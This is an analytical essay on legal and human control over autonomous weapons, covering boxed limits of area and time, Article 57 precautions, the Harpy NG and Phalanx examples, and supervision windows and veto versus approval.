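People under pressure don't always assess targets well either. The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standards to dynamic and deliberate targeting, but accept that staff may know less about a target when time is short. NATO also has a separate category, "combat engagement", for action so immediate that neither type of targeting is feasible. Roorda notes that units responding to an enemy attack in this way don't need approval for each strike. A boxed weapon should therefore be compared with a hurried officer or a soldier under fire. Still, a soldier who notices something odd about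 a vehicle can hold fire without an instruction covering that oddity, while the munition holds fire only if its profile or some other instruction happens to exclude the vehicle.

### Judging a whole class in advance

For some targets, not knowing their position makes no legal difference. Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy warships from crossing an empty stretch of ocean. The ships' positions are unknown, but nobody lives in the area, and a good enough sensor can tell the ships from anything else there. The commander can therefore judge beforehand that an attack on any ship matching the profile will be lawful wherever in the area it happens.

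Amoroso and Tamburrini accept much of this reply. They say that in "fully structured scenarios", such as the high seas, people take the core targeting decisions at the planning or activation stage, even when the targeting is dynamic. Their 2021 article adds deserts without civilians to these scenarios. They therefore concede an important point, that people can sometimes judge an attack without knowing where the target is.

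They still don't think a box is enough, and want control at level 3 even on the high seas. The person who approves the attack would check whether anything had changed, and whether anyone aboard had surrendered or was out of action. They would accept level 5 only within limits of space and time so tight that people could reliably trace every targeting decision to a human operator. But this demand for approval is based on what may happen after launch, which is a separate objection from unforeseen targets. The defenders of the box are right about unforeseen targets on the open ocean.

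The ocean has to be fairly empty, though. A neutral country's frigate can look like an enemy one, so the profile needs something that tells them apart, such as radar emissions. Even that may fail if both navies bought the same radar. In the right place, this reply works for on-call targets, for known targets with an uncertain position and for unexpected members of a known class. It would also work for the missile launcher in an uninhabited desert, but it doesn't help with the launcher among the villages or the unfamiliar vehicle.

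### Instructions for contingencies

Planners can also try to anticipate the circumstances in which a target might appear. In 2023, Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients record what treatment they would want if they later became unable to decide. Commanders would deliberate before a mission and record what an autonomous system is allowed to do in future situations. Devitt intends the directives for operations that move too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that nobody could stay attentive throughout.

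A directive for the launcher might permit an attack if the missile is raised and no building stands within 300 metres. If a building were nearby, the munition would follow the launcher until the launcher moved away from it. The munition would leave alone any object it could not classify. The box would then contain conditions about the moment of attack as well as a place, a period and a profile. This answers part of the criticism, because the planners have assessed several situations and decided what should happen in each, although they still don't know which will arise.

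Armed forces already plan in a similar way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want planners to anticipate urgent targets and plan for them, and commanders issue criteria for attacking them. But when such a target appears, people carry out the sequence of steps, from finding and fixing it to engaging it and assessing the result. A directive would transfer most of that sequence to the weapon, including deciding whether the criteria apply.

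That decision can use only facts the weapon can measure. A munition with a good map can calculate its target's distance from the nearest building. It is much harder to establish whether anyone is inside, and no measurement can determine whether the expected harm would be excessive. Planners could replace these questions with cautious minimum distances from buildings, but that would rule out many lawful attacks.

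Planners must also think of the right conditions. Five yes-or-no facts produce 32 combinations and ten produce 1,024, so any practical directive needs a default for the cases it doesn't mention. The weapon will either fail to attack targets in unforeseen circumstances, if the default is to hold fire, or attack in circumstances that nobody assessed. Adding conditions therefore reduces the number of cases in which planners face the original dilemma but doesn't eliminate it.

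The medical comparison is weakest here because a doctor reading a patient's directive at the bedside can consider whether the patient meant it to apply to this illness, while the weapon has only the conditions the planners wrote. Directives are therefore useful for on-call targets and for the launcher, as long as sensors can check the relevant facts. For the unfamiliar vehicle, the only safe instruction is to leave it alone, or to report it if the munition has a working radio.

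### Sending a new box

With a radio link, staff can postpone what Roorda calls the point of no return until they have the missing facts. They might launch the munition with permission to search the whole circle but not to attack. When the munition or another drone finds the launcher at the edge of a wood, staff examine the surroundings, weigh the likely harm and send a new box, perhaps 300 metres across and valid for five minutes. NATO's account of dynamic targeting already includes redirecting weapons and other assets in this way.

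This reply can cover all four kinds of target, including the unfamiliar vehicle, because people can investigate an object after it appears, but they have to be quick. Suppose the launcher stays in place for twenty minutes. If staff take three minutes to notice it and eight to judge the attack, and the munition flies for five, the munition arrives with four minutes to spare. If the judgement takes thirteen minutes, the munition arrives a minute after the launcher has left.

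The reply also removes one attraction of a box, which is that it works without a radio link. An enemy with valuable launchers will probably try to jam the link. If it fails, the munition has only its previous instructions, so staff must decide before launch whether those still apply. And when an officer draws a 300-metre box around a launcher that is the only vehicle there, the officer has in effect selected the target, and the machine only has to find it again and steer. That is much closer to level 1 than to level 5, and it supports Amoroso and Tamburrini's view that some decisions have to wait until the mission is under way.

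None of these replies covers an unfamiliar object among civilian ones when the link is down or time is too short. In those conditions, the launcher in a village also remains a problem if the lawfulness of the attack depends on something the munition cannot measure. Roorda, a leading defender of control through planning, would rather have a commander who is in doubt postpone or cancel the attack, even if the target gets away. Roorda also suggests limiting operations that lead to dynamic targeting.

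For a force that follows this advice, the drawback of boxed autonomy is missed targets rather than unlawful attacks. The drawback is minor if pilots can reach the launcher and pick it out themselves, because a box on the munition doesn't stop people from attacking by other means. It is much more serious if enemy air defences keep the pilots away and jamming cuts the link. Commanders would then be under the most pressure to widen the box, and they could do so under a policy that sets no maximum size.

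## When conditions inside the box change after launch

A box can fail even when the staff know which target they want and where it is, not just with targets of opportunity. Before launch, a commander judges that the attack will be lawful based on facts about a particular hour, such as that the road is empty, the farm workers have gone home and the radar on the hill is switched on. A munition that searches for most of a day can strike long after anybody last checked those facts. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore doubt that a box is enough even for some planned attacks, and give the Harpy NG as an example.

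### Nine hours over an air-defence site

The Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that hunts radars, can stay in the air for nine hours, three more than the original Harpy, according to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016). Palladyne AI's sales page, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, gives nine hours as the limit for the whole mission, so the search must be shorter. The original's top speed is 185 kilometres an hour. If the new model is no faster, flying to an area 370 kilometres away would take at least two of the nine hours.

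Israel Aerospace Industries' *HARPY NG Brochure* (2025) advertises the weapon as fully autonomous. The company's Harop can also search for targets for nine hours, but a remote operator supervises it and can abort the attack, according to the *HAROP Brochure* (2025). A manufacturer can therefore build a weapon with long endurance and still keep a person supervising it.

The Harpy responds to one kind of change. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how it compares each radar signal with a stored library of hostile ones and breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. But a school bus that breaks down beside the antenna doesn't change the signal, so the signal still matches the library.

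Some parts of the commander's judgement may stay valid longer than others. An enemy air-defence radar is military by nature, so its legal status will probably be the same nine hours later, but the reason for destroying it may not last that long. If the commander launched the Harpy to clear the way for an air raid and headquarters cancelled the raid in the third hour, destroying the radar is then worth less, and civilian harm that would have been proportionate at launch may now be excessive.

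The surroundings usually change fastest. If a site is empty at launch and has a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of gaining occupants in any given hour, the chance that somebody has arrived is about 2.5 per cent after half an hour and 37 per cent after nine hours. Shrinking the search area would not reduce this risk, because people would be arriving at the target itself. The staff would need a shorter period, a site that civilians cannot reach, or another check of the site before the strike.

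### Three failures with different causes

Amoroso and Tamburrini mention civilians who enter the box, erratic changes, and enemies who deliberately do something surprising. These can cause three different failures.

When civilians come near a real target, as with the school bus, better target recognition would not help, because the weapon has already identified the right object. If the attack has become unlawful, it is because of people the target profile does not describe.

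In other cases a protected object matches the profile, and fighting can bring such objects into the box. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a weapon that searches for utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers and could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. A road that was empty at dawn may fill by noon if a nearby town begins to evacuate.

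An enemy, unlike traffic, adapts to the weapon and can also create misleading conditions on purpose. A radar crew might park beside a clinic before switching on, or put a transmitter that imitates the radar on the roof of a block of flats. The ICRC counts hacking, false signals and other countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. An enemy who shelters behind civilians breaks the law, but the attacker must still take the usual precautions to protect those civilians.

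### A rough model of exposure

The risk from lookalikes can be put into a simple model. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real weapon. Let r be the number of non-targets, such as civilian lorries, that arrive in each square kilometre per hour. A is the area in square kilometres, T is the search time in hours, and p is the chance that the weapon mistakes any one arrival for a target. Then:

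expected mistakes = r × A × T × p

chance of at least one mistake = 1 − exp(−r × A × T × p)

The exponential comes from assuming that lorries arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. Every row of the table uses r = 0.02 and p = 0.01, and the top row takes its dimensions from the dawn tank hunt on an empty plain.

| Area | Time | Expected arrivals | Expected mistakes | Chance of at least one |
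|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km² | 40 minutes | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 50 km² | 4 hours | 4 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 200 km² | 9 hours | 36 | 0.36 | 30% |

The exposure is nine times higher in the bottom row than in the middle row, although the weapon is equally accurate in both. Robert Work said Pentagon officials had this worry about the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition. The last column is the useful one for a munition that destroys itself when it attacks, since it can make only one mistake.

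The size of the box also affects how likely a match is to be correct. Assume one real target is present and the weapon recognises it nine times in ten. If the weapon only reported its matches, about 96 per cent of them would be correct in the four-hour box and about 71 per cent in the nine-hour box. If the real target drove away after launch, every match would be wrong, but the weapon would still treat matches the same way.

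The model assumes that the weapon inspects every arrival once, with the same chance of error each time. Real conditions break these assumptions in both directions:

- **Traffic has rush hours and convoys.** A nine-hour search that begins at three in the morning lasts until noon, so an average taken at night is too low. If lorries travel in groups of eight and the software judges each group as a whole, the chance of any mistake in the largest box falls from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent. A weapon with several warheads might then attack the entire group.
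- **Errors repeat.** An average error of 1 per cent may mean that the software is nearly always right about most lorries and nearly always wrong about one model. If a depot for that model lies inside the box, the average is no guide. Launching ten munitions with the same software doesn't provide ten independent opinions either.
- **The weapon may look too little or too often.** A narrow field of view means that it misses some arrivals, which lowers the risk. Circling back raises it. Ten separate looks at the same lorry, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of error, give almost a 10 per cent chance of a mistake.
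- **The search may end early.** A munition that finds a real target in the first hour makes no mistakes in the other eight.

The model fails completely when the enemy uses deception, because the enemy then chooses how many false targets arrive and how convincing they are. It also does not cover civilians near a real target or lookalikes already in the area at launch, which the staff are supposed to have checked for.

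### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol lists specific precautions for attacks. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians when circumstances permit. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but Sari and the ICRC regard the duty to verify targets as customary law, which applies whether or not a state has joined.

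"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given both military and humanitarian considerations. The attacker's duty is therefore to make a proper effort to verify the target, and an attacker who does so but is still mistaken has not broken it. Governments disagree about how sure the attacker must be. According to Sari, Norway requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. A match that is right 71 per cent of the time, as in the nine-hour box, would meet the Norwegian standard but would probably not meet the French one.

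The duty to cancel or suspend is harder to reconcile with an unsupervised search. It applies when a problem "becomes apparent". The ICRC holds that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions by themselves, because the duty to cancel continues. It therefore rejects the kind of argument a defender of the box could make, that if nobody is watching, nothing becomes apparent and nobody breaks the rule. It also holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a commander from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. On that view, a commander who could do the same job with a Harop, which an operator can call back, may have to use it instead of a Harpy. This argument is weaker if jamming would cut the Harop's link, since the Harop would then offer no extra protection.

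Lawyers also disagree about when the attack begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, and compares this with the law on mines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays the mine. On this view, a commander must assess, at activation, every strike that might happen anywhere in the area at any time, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits. It wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, for a limited time in a limited area, where no civilians are present. It also wants people to be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon, and where they cannot, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

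These proposals are fairly close to existing practice. The ICRC reports that militaries use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent, and that an operator supervises almost all of them. Long unsupervised searches are unusual. But the law doesn't specify how long a commander's assessment stays valid after activation. Sari cites Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, who treated this as an open question in 2021.

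### Verifying a target that nobody has picked

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, thinks the ICRC places the assessment at the wrong moment. In Sari's analysis, verification means gathering information about an object, assessing how reliable that information is, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. Sari calls this last task "individuation". In an ordinary planned attack, headquarters does most of the verification, and the crew completes it by identifying the target just before firing.

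With the Harpy, people make the legal decision before launch, when they classify a type of radar as a military objective and add its signals to the library. The weapon then gathers signals, compares them with the library and selects one radar. Sari compares this with a hypothetical mission for a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition with software that learns what types of target look like. If this weapon searched an area for both air-defence vehicles and artillery, it would also have to rank the objects it found and keep track of the one it chose. It would rely on visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, whereas a hostile radar signal is more direct evidence because it defines the class of target. The weapon would therefore do more of the verification, and do it less reliably.

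Sari's main argument depends on the words "the objectives to be attacked", which refer to particular objects, not to classes. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. When a commander activates a weapon that will choose its own target, nobody can have finished verifying the target, because it has not been chosen yet. Proportionality raises the same problem, because nobody can weigh the harm around a target before knowing which target it is. Military manuals also treat verification as a continuing task. Britain's requires staff to keep reviewing target lists, and under the Danish and Norwegian manuals a place on an approved list is not enough.

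Sari sees three ways to comply after activation. The weapon can send what its sensors detect to a person, who makes the remaining judgements, although this slows the attack. The weapon can make those judgements itself, but current systems cannot judge proportionality. Or its designers can programme it to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, so that no proportionality judgement is needed. This third option is the most realistic for a weapon without a radio link, but Sari concedes that it would severely limit the weapon's usefulness. It is also difficult to avoid every attack that might damage some civilian object. To break off in this way, the Harpy would need sensors that could detect people or buildings near the radar as well as the radar's signal.

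The ICRC insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to machines. Sari objects that if people must complete every legal assessment before activation, and one part of verification cannot be completed until the weapon has chosen an object, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. Neither the ICRC nor most governments believe that. Sari would therefore drop the rule against delegation and ask whether the machine can do the task well enough. People would still have to take part where they could feasibly do so and would be more reliable, other things being equal.

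The dilemma is less strict than it looks, because a commander who knows that every radar of a certain type in the area is hostile and isolated has, for practical purposes, checked whichever one the weapon picks. Checking the individual radar separately would add nothing. After several hours in a populated area it could add a great deal, and Sari is right to insist on it there. A Harpy could do little of this later checking. It can confirm that a radar is of the right type, which is the part of the judgement that goes out of date most slowly, but it cannot reassess the harm to people nearby, which goes out of date fastest.

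### Wood's defence of limits set beforehand

Wood (2026), whose case for boxed weapons rests on responsibility, argues that control need not continue after launch. Following Sean Welsh, Wood distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In Wood's view, control in the policy loop is enough if the users understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do. The weapon then extends their will, as a thermostat does. Somebody who sets an office thermostat in the morning and forgets that a visitor with a medical condition is coming may make the visitor ill. The thermostat was still under control, and the person who set it is to blame.

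Wood grants that circumstances can change after release, even while a bullet is in the air, and that a longer gap between release and impact will probably require more extensive precautions. Wood's defence does not cover weapons that keep learning during a mission, and it assumes that users are trying to obey the law.

It works best against lookalikes. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration but cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farms, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They can also add a camera and require every sensor to indicate a tank. In the exposure model, these measures reduce r and p, while a tighter box reduces A and T. The measures can still fail, because farmers often work through the night at harvest time, and a bulldozer will trigger all three sensors if each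 responds to something large, loud and heavy. An extra sensor therefore helps only if its errors differ from those of the others.

Wood's reply to the problem of civilians arriving beside a real target preserves responsibility better than it protects the civilians. Wood compares the case to that of a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. If they are, the soldier still controlled the grenade and must answer for the choice. That is convincing, but a grenade explodes within seconds, before anyone could learn anything useful. Over nine hours, headquarters might hear from a drone crew that families have moved in beside the radar, and have no way to call the munition back. Wood is right that the law doesn't require a weapon to adapt to new moral information, but it does require people to do what they feasibly can to cancel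 an unlawful attack. What they can do depends partly on which weapon they chose.

Deception is the hardest case for Wood, whose examples of things going wrong are all matters of chance: wind, scattering grenade fragments and a stray bulldozer. Careful limits make a weapon more predictable to its users, but also to an enemy who discovers them. Commanders can exclude places where a decoy would endanger civilians, and can change the rules between missions. A commander who ignores a known trick is plainly responsible for the result. If the trick is new, the commander may have foreseen that the enemy would try something but been unable to foresee what. The trick will work against every munition already in the air unless people can still intervene.

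Wood has a good answer to the fear that nobody will be accountable, at least where users could foresee the danger. But limits set at launch prevent harm only from dangers that someone had already thought of, which is why Amoroso and Tamburrini see a "fail-safe" role for people during the mission as well as before it.

### How tight is tight enough

Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept very small boxes, where people can trace targeting decisions "entirely and reliably" to human operators. In boxes this small, the commander's judgement has almost no time to become outdated. If a Brimstone missile searches ten square kilometres for twenty seconds, with the same invented values for r and p, a newly arrived lorry would cause a mistake about once in 90,000 launches. Nearly all the remaining risk would come from vehicles already there, which the crew can look for immediately before firing.

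The joint review does not put a figure on the exception, and traceability alone does not supply one, since Wood could say that every strike by a Harpy is traceable to the officer who set its limits. The word "reliably" must therefore require the officer to know what the weapon will find, not merely to have signed the order. Amoroso's own 2020 book, which Sari quotes, sets a clearer limit by accepting a proportionality calculation made at the planning stage only for deliberate attacks by weapons that cannot loiter. That would exclude even the forty-minute tank hunt, whereas the joint review might allow it if the staff could keep civilians off the plain.

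The two sides differ little over short searches of empty ground, since Wood also thinks that responsible use requires narrow limits of time and place. They differ much more over a Harpy NG that spends most of a day above inhabited areas. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception would not cover that mission, however carefully the commander had chosen the radar signals in the weapon's library.

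## How supervision works and how much time a veto needs

Nobody can call back a Harpy if families move in beside a radar five hours into its search. Under supervised autonomy, a person monitors the weapon and can stop it in such cases. The policy works only if that person notices the problem, understands it and acts before the weapon strikes, so its value depends heavily on how much time they have.

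### From alert to stop command

Suppose a loitering munition with a camera and a radio link is searching for an air-defence radar. Its receiver detects a signal, and its software tracks the source and classifies it as hostile. The munition then either signals that it will attack in twenty seconds or begins its dive and reports this. An operator many kilometres away sees a symbol, an image and perhaps a countdown on a screen. To stop the attack, the operator has to notice the alert, work out what the image shows, decide that the attack would be wrong and press a button. The command then has to reach the munition while it can still pull out of its dive.

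If a school bus has broken down beside the antenna, one slow step may be enough to kill the children. If the munition announces its attack first, the operator has the twenty seconds plus the length of the dive to veto it, but if it dives at once, the operator has only the dive. The link delays both the image and the stop command. If the image is two seconds old and the command takes another second to arrive, the operator is effectively three seconds late, even before taking any time to decide.

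Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 2)*, separates monitoring, which means observing what a weapon does, from control, which means being able to change it, and argues that in combat neither is an effective check without the other. An operator who loses the command link can't stop a strike even while watching it, and a working stop button is little use if the display has frozen and the operator can't see when to press it.

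### When nobody answers

Supervision gives the person a veto, so the weapon attacks unless somebody stops it. Under approval, level 3 on Sharkey's scale, the weapon attacks only if somebody agrees. Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, explained the difference to diplomats in Geneva in a talk published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015).

Requiring a person's approval and giving that person a veto produce the same result whenever the person answers in time. If the person is late, distracted, dead or cut off, the weapon attacks under a veto but not under an approval requirement. A ship's crew facing a missile may reasonably prefer the veto, since the missile could sink the ship if nobody approves the defence in time. When a munition is chasing a lorry, a lack of approval usually means only that the lorry escapes.

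The same weapon can offer both supervised and approval modes. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that published Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey, describes the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that its maker originally designed to carry out every step alone. Prospective customers worried about mistakes, so the company added a supervised mode and an approval mode. In the approval mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to shoot. The company said every customer at the time had chosen the approval mode.

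Designers can also treat a lost link differently from an operator who doesn't respond. Trophy, an Israeli system that protects armoured vehicles from rockets, reportedly shuts down on an unmanned vehicle when contact with the remote operator is lost. This prevents jamming from turning a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one, but it also lets an enemy disable Trophy by jamming the link.

Scharre told the diplomats that a person could authorise attacks on newly found targets over a link only about as fast as a 56K dial-up modem. Such a link carries about 7 kilobytes a second, so a small still image of 35 kilobytes would take about five seconds to send. That delay is tolerable if the munition can circle while it waits.

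### Which failures of a box a supervisor can repair

A supervisor can catch many of the wrong attacks a box allows. A camera may show civilians beside the target, a lorry the software has mistaken for a launcher, or a crew climbing out with their hands up. Headquarters can pass on information the munition's sensors could not detect, such as the cancellation of the air raid that justified the attack. A person may also recognise a decoy that matches the target profile.

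A veto can only stop attacks. If a munition flies past an unfamiliar jamming vehicle without attacking it, the supervisor has nothing to veto and would need a separate power to redirect the munition. The supervisor also cannot act on what the display leaves out, such as people inside a building.

Supervision also doesn't automatically make a large box safe. In the earlier model of a nine-hour search over 200 square kilometres, a supervisor would have to reject about three in ten of the targets the munition chose, each time before it finished its dive.

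### Phalanx

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised defences for ships, bases or vehicles. One example is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that American warships have carried since 1980 to shoot down missiles that get past their other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx can search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire at a target, then check whether it has destroyed it, all by itself.

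According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the search radar picks up an incoming object about 10 nautical miles away, and the software starts tracking it and ranks it against other threats. At about 5 miles, a second radar locks on. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles, and the second radar tracks both the bullets and the missile so the gun can correct its aim. The gun stops firing when the target vanishes from the radar or breaks up, then turns to the next threat.

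Phalanx's target profile is based entirely on movement. The software checks whether the object is approaching, whether it could hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between a minimum and a maximum that an operator can adjust. Phalanx doesn't recognise the radio signals that friendly aircraft send to identify themselves, so the crew has to protect those aircraft by other means.

The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* describes the Phalanx gun's three modes. In manual mode people control the gun, in semi-automatic mode it needs their approval to fire, and in fully automatic mode it fires on its own, though an operator in the ship's combat information centre can override it. The article discusses a video in which a Phalanx points its barrel at a passing airliner while sailors laugh and tell it "no". The gun eventually lowers its barrel, but its mode was what protected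 the airliner, since a Phalanx can track an object without permission to shoot it.

Three accidents show how much depends on the mode:

- **Standby.** In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The Phalanx was on standby and did not fire.
- **Automatic.** In 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar, to decoy an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on the nearby USS Jarrett fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody was hurt.
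- **Manual.** In 1996 the gunnery officer of the Japanese destroyer Yugiri ordered fire during an exercise before an American jet towing a target was clear of the gun. The Phalanx shot down the jet, and both crew members ejected.

The attack on the Stark shows why navies want a weapon that can fire without waiting for a person. But human approval does not rule out mistakes, since the Yugiri's officer had full control and used it badly.

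On the Jarrett, a veto would have had to be extremely fast. Early versions of the gun fired 3,000 rounds a minute, so an operator who took two seconds to react would have let it fire 100 rounds. Scharre and Horowitz accept that a supervisor may be too late to prevent the first wrong attack but point out that he or she can still prevent more. That helps with a gun that holds 1,550 rounds, but with a munition that destroys itself on its first target, it helps only if the supervisor can also stop other munitions.

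Ships suit this kind of supervision because the gun's usual targets are missiles rather than people, and the open sea has few bystanders. The crew are also on board with the gun, so no enemy can jam the link between them, and they can disable the hardware if a stop command fails. SIPRI notes that Centurion, the land version, fires only at incoming projectiles, whereas the naval version can also fire at fast boats. SIPRI attributes this restriction to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong target or causing other damage.

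Most of these advantages come from a narrow target profile, a small defended area and relatively empty surroundings, which are features of a box and don't require the supervisor to react quickly. The crew often makes its most useful decisions before any missile appears, when it chooses the mode, sets the speed limits and keeps friendly aircraft away. Phalanx's long service therefore doesn't prove that a last-second veto works.

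### The decision window for one missile

The decision window is the time a person has to judge an attack before it is too late to make it or stop it. For a single incoming missile, a simple formula gives the longest possible window:

decision window = (detection distance − last safe intercept distance) ÷ speed − machine and link delay

The last safe intercept distance is the shortest distance from the ship at which destroying the missile still protects the ship. If the missile breaks up any closer, its debris may still hit the ship. The delay covers processing, the display, the operator's command and the time the defender's bullets or missile take to reach the target. The numbers in the table are invented, and every row uses a last safe intercept distance of 1.5 kilometres.

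| Missile speed | Detection distance | Delay | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 15 km | 5 s | 40 s |
| 900 m/s | 15 km | 5 s | 10 s |
| 900 m/s | 15 km | 3 s | 12 s |
| 300 m/s | 5 km | 5 s | about 7 s |

A person who needs 12 seconds can judge the first missile with 28 seconds to spare but runs out of time on the second. Cutting the delay by two seconds would leave just enough time for the second. The last row shows that a slow missile that flies low and appears late leaves less time than a fast one that the radar detects early.

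The formula tends to overstate the time available for a veto, because it assumes that the gun holds fire until the last safe moment. If the gun opens fire at 2 nautical miles, as Phalanx does, a supervisor who wants to prevent the first shot has to act sooner, and the first two windows shrink to about 33 and 8 seconds. Designers could delay firing to give the supervisor longer, but the gun would then have less time to correct its aim or deal with another missile.

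In practice, much of the warning time goes on work other than deciding what to do. On the American television programme *60 Minutes* (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*), the captain of the destroyer USS Mason described defending against ballistic missiles from Yemen in 2024. The ship could detect a missile one to two minutes away, but the captain had only 9 to 15 seconds to decide how to respond. An admiral on the programme said the missiles travelled at about 3,000 miles an hour (1,340 metres a second), so a missile would cover 12 to 20 kilometres while the captain decided.

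Phalanx fires at any missiles that get past this stage. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used it to destroy a missile that had come within a nautical mile of the ship, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). At 300 metres a second, the missile would have hit the ship in about six seconds.

Some weapons leave effectively no time for a veto. The systems that protect tanks must destroy a rocket within moments of its launch. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away. Nobody can supervise individual shots at that speed. The crew can switch the system off, so they control when it operates but not what it hits.

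### How many weapons one person can watch

A person with enough time to judge one attack may not have enough for two. Research on supervising robots offers an estimate called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate it to two quantities:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot keeps working usefully, counted from when the person starts attending to it. Interaction time is how long that attention takes. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, uses neglect time instead of activity time. Neglect time is how long the person can ignore the robot. Fan-out is then neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one for the robot the person is attending to.

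Suppose several armed drones patrol an area. Each raises an alert every 120 seconds on average, and the supervisor takes 20 seconds to judge each alert. Fan-out is 120 ÷ 20, or six drones. Using the neglect time of 100 seconds gives the same answer, since 100 ÷ 20 + 1 is also six.

Six is far too many for a veto, however. The estimate assumes that alerts arrive one at a time and keep the supervisor constantly busy. If two robots exploring a building need help at once, one can wait. Later versions of the formula allow for such waiting, but a drone under a veto doesn't wait for the supervisor. If its attack goes ahead 30 seconds after the alert, and the supervisor spends the first 20 on another drone, only 10 seconds are left for a judgement that takes 20.

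With six drones and alerts at random times, about 34 per cent of alerts would come less than ten seconds after one from another drone, too soon for the supervisor to judge both. With two drones, the figure is about 8 per cent. Backlogs from earlier alerts would make both figures worse. Under a veto, this overload lets attacks go ahead without anyone having judged them, whereas under approval it would delay or prevent attacks.

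*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats interface design and the robot's autonomy as factors that determine how much time a person can spare for other robots. If a clearer image cuts the judgement from 20 seconds to 10, fan-out rises from six to twelve. But it rises just as much if the supervisor halves the time by looking less carefully. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, would therefore appear in the formula as an improvement. A military that uses fan-out to set staffing levels also has to measure how many wrong attacks its supervisors catch.

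### A legal minimum of five seconds

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, proposed that Congress require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The proposal exempts defensive systems that cannot work with any delay, presumably including Phalanx in automatic mode.

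The group bases the number on research into how quickly people grasp a situation. It puts the minimum at about three seconds and finds that understanding keeps improving until about seven, after which extra time helps less. One of its main sources is a 2017 laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. A driver looking up at the road has to work out where the other cars are, but someone judging an attack must also decide whether the target is lawful and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, so the driving figures are probably too low for attacks.

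The proposed five-second minimum also fits poorly with the group's own evidence. The group discusses accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, and argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process and override a recommendation. Yet the rule would allow windows that short. The missile at 900 metres a second leaves a ten-second window, which is twice the minimum but too short for a person who needs 12 seconds to judge it. The group answers that five seconds is a minimum and not a guarantee, and that operators also need training, good displays and a command culture that expects them to question the machine.

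In five seconds, a trained operator looking at the right screen could probably notice an obvious error, such as a school bus that the software has labelled a missile launcher. The operator could also compare a track's speed and course with those of a friendly aircraft the crew expected. The operator would not have time to ask headquarters whether the raid is still on, move a drone for a better view or find out who is in the house next door. An operator with five seconds therefore has some chance of acting as Amoroso and Tamburrini's "fail-safe actor", but very little chance of judging proportionality.

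The rule would also have the least effect where time is shortest, because it excludes the defensive systems that cannot wait five seconds. It would mostly cover offensive weapons, many of which could wait much longer. A loitering munition with an hour of fuel can usually circle for several minutes while someone studies the target. A five-second legal minimum might even encourage manufacturers to design for five seconds when they could have offered sixty.

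The group presents the measure as a way to keep a "human in the loop" and make semi-autonomous operation the default. But a delay alone does neither, because if the weapon fires after five seconds unless someone objects, the person has only a veto. To require approval, the law would have to prohibit the weapon from firing until somebody agrees, and the exact number of seconds would then matter much less.

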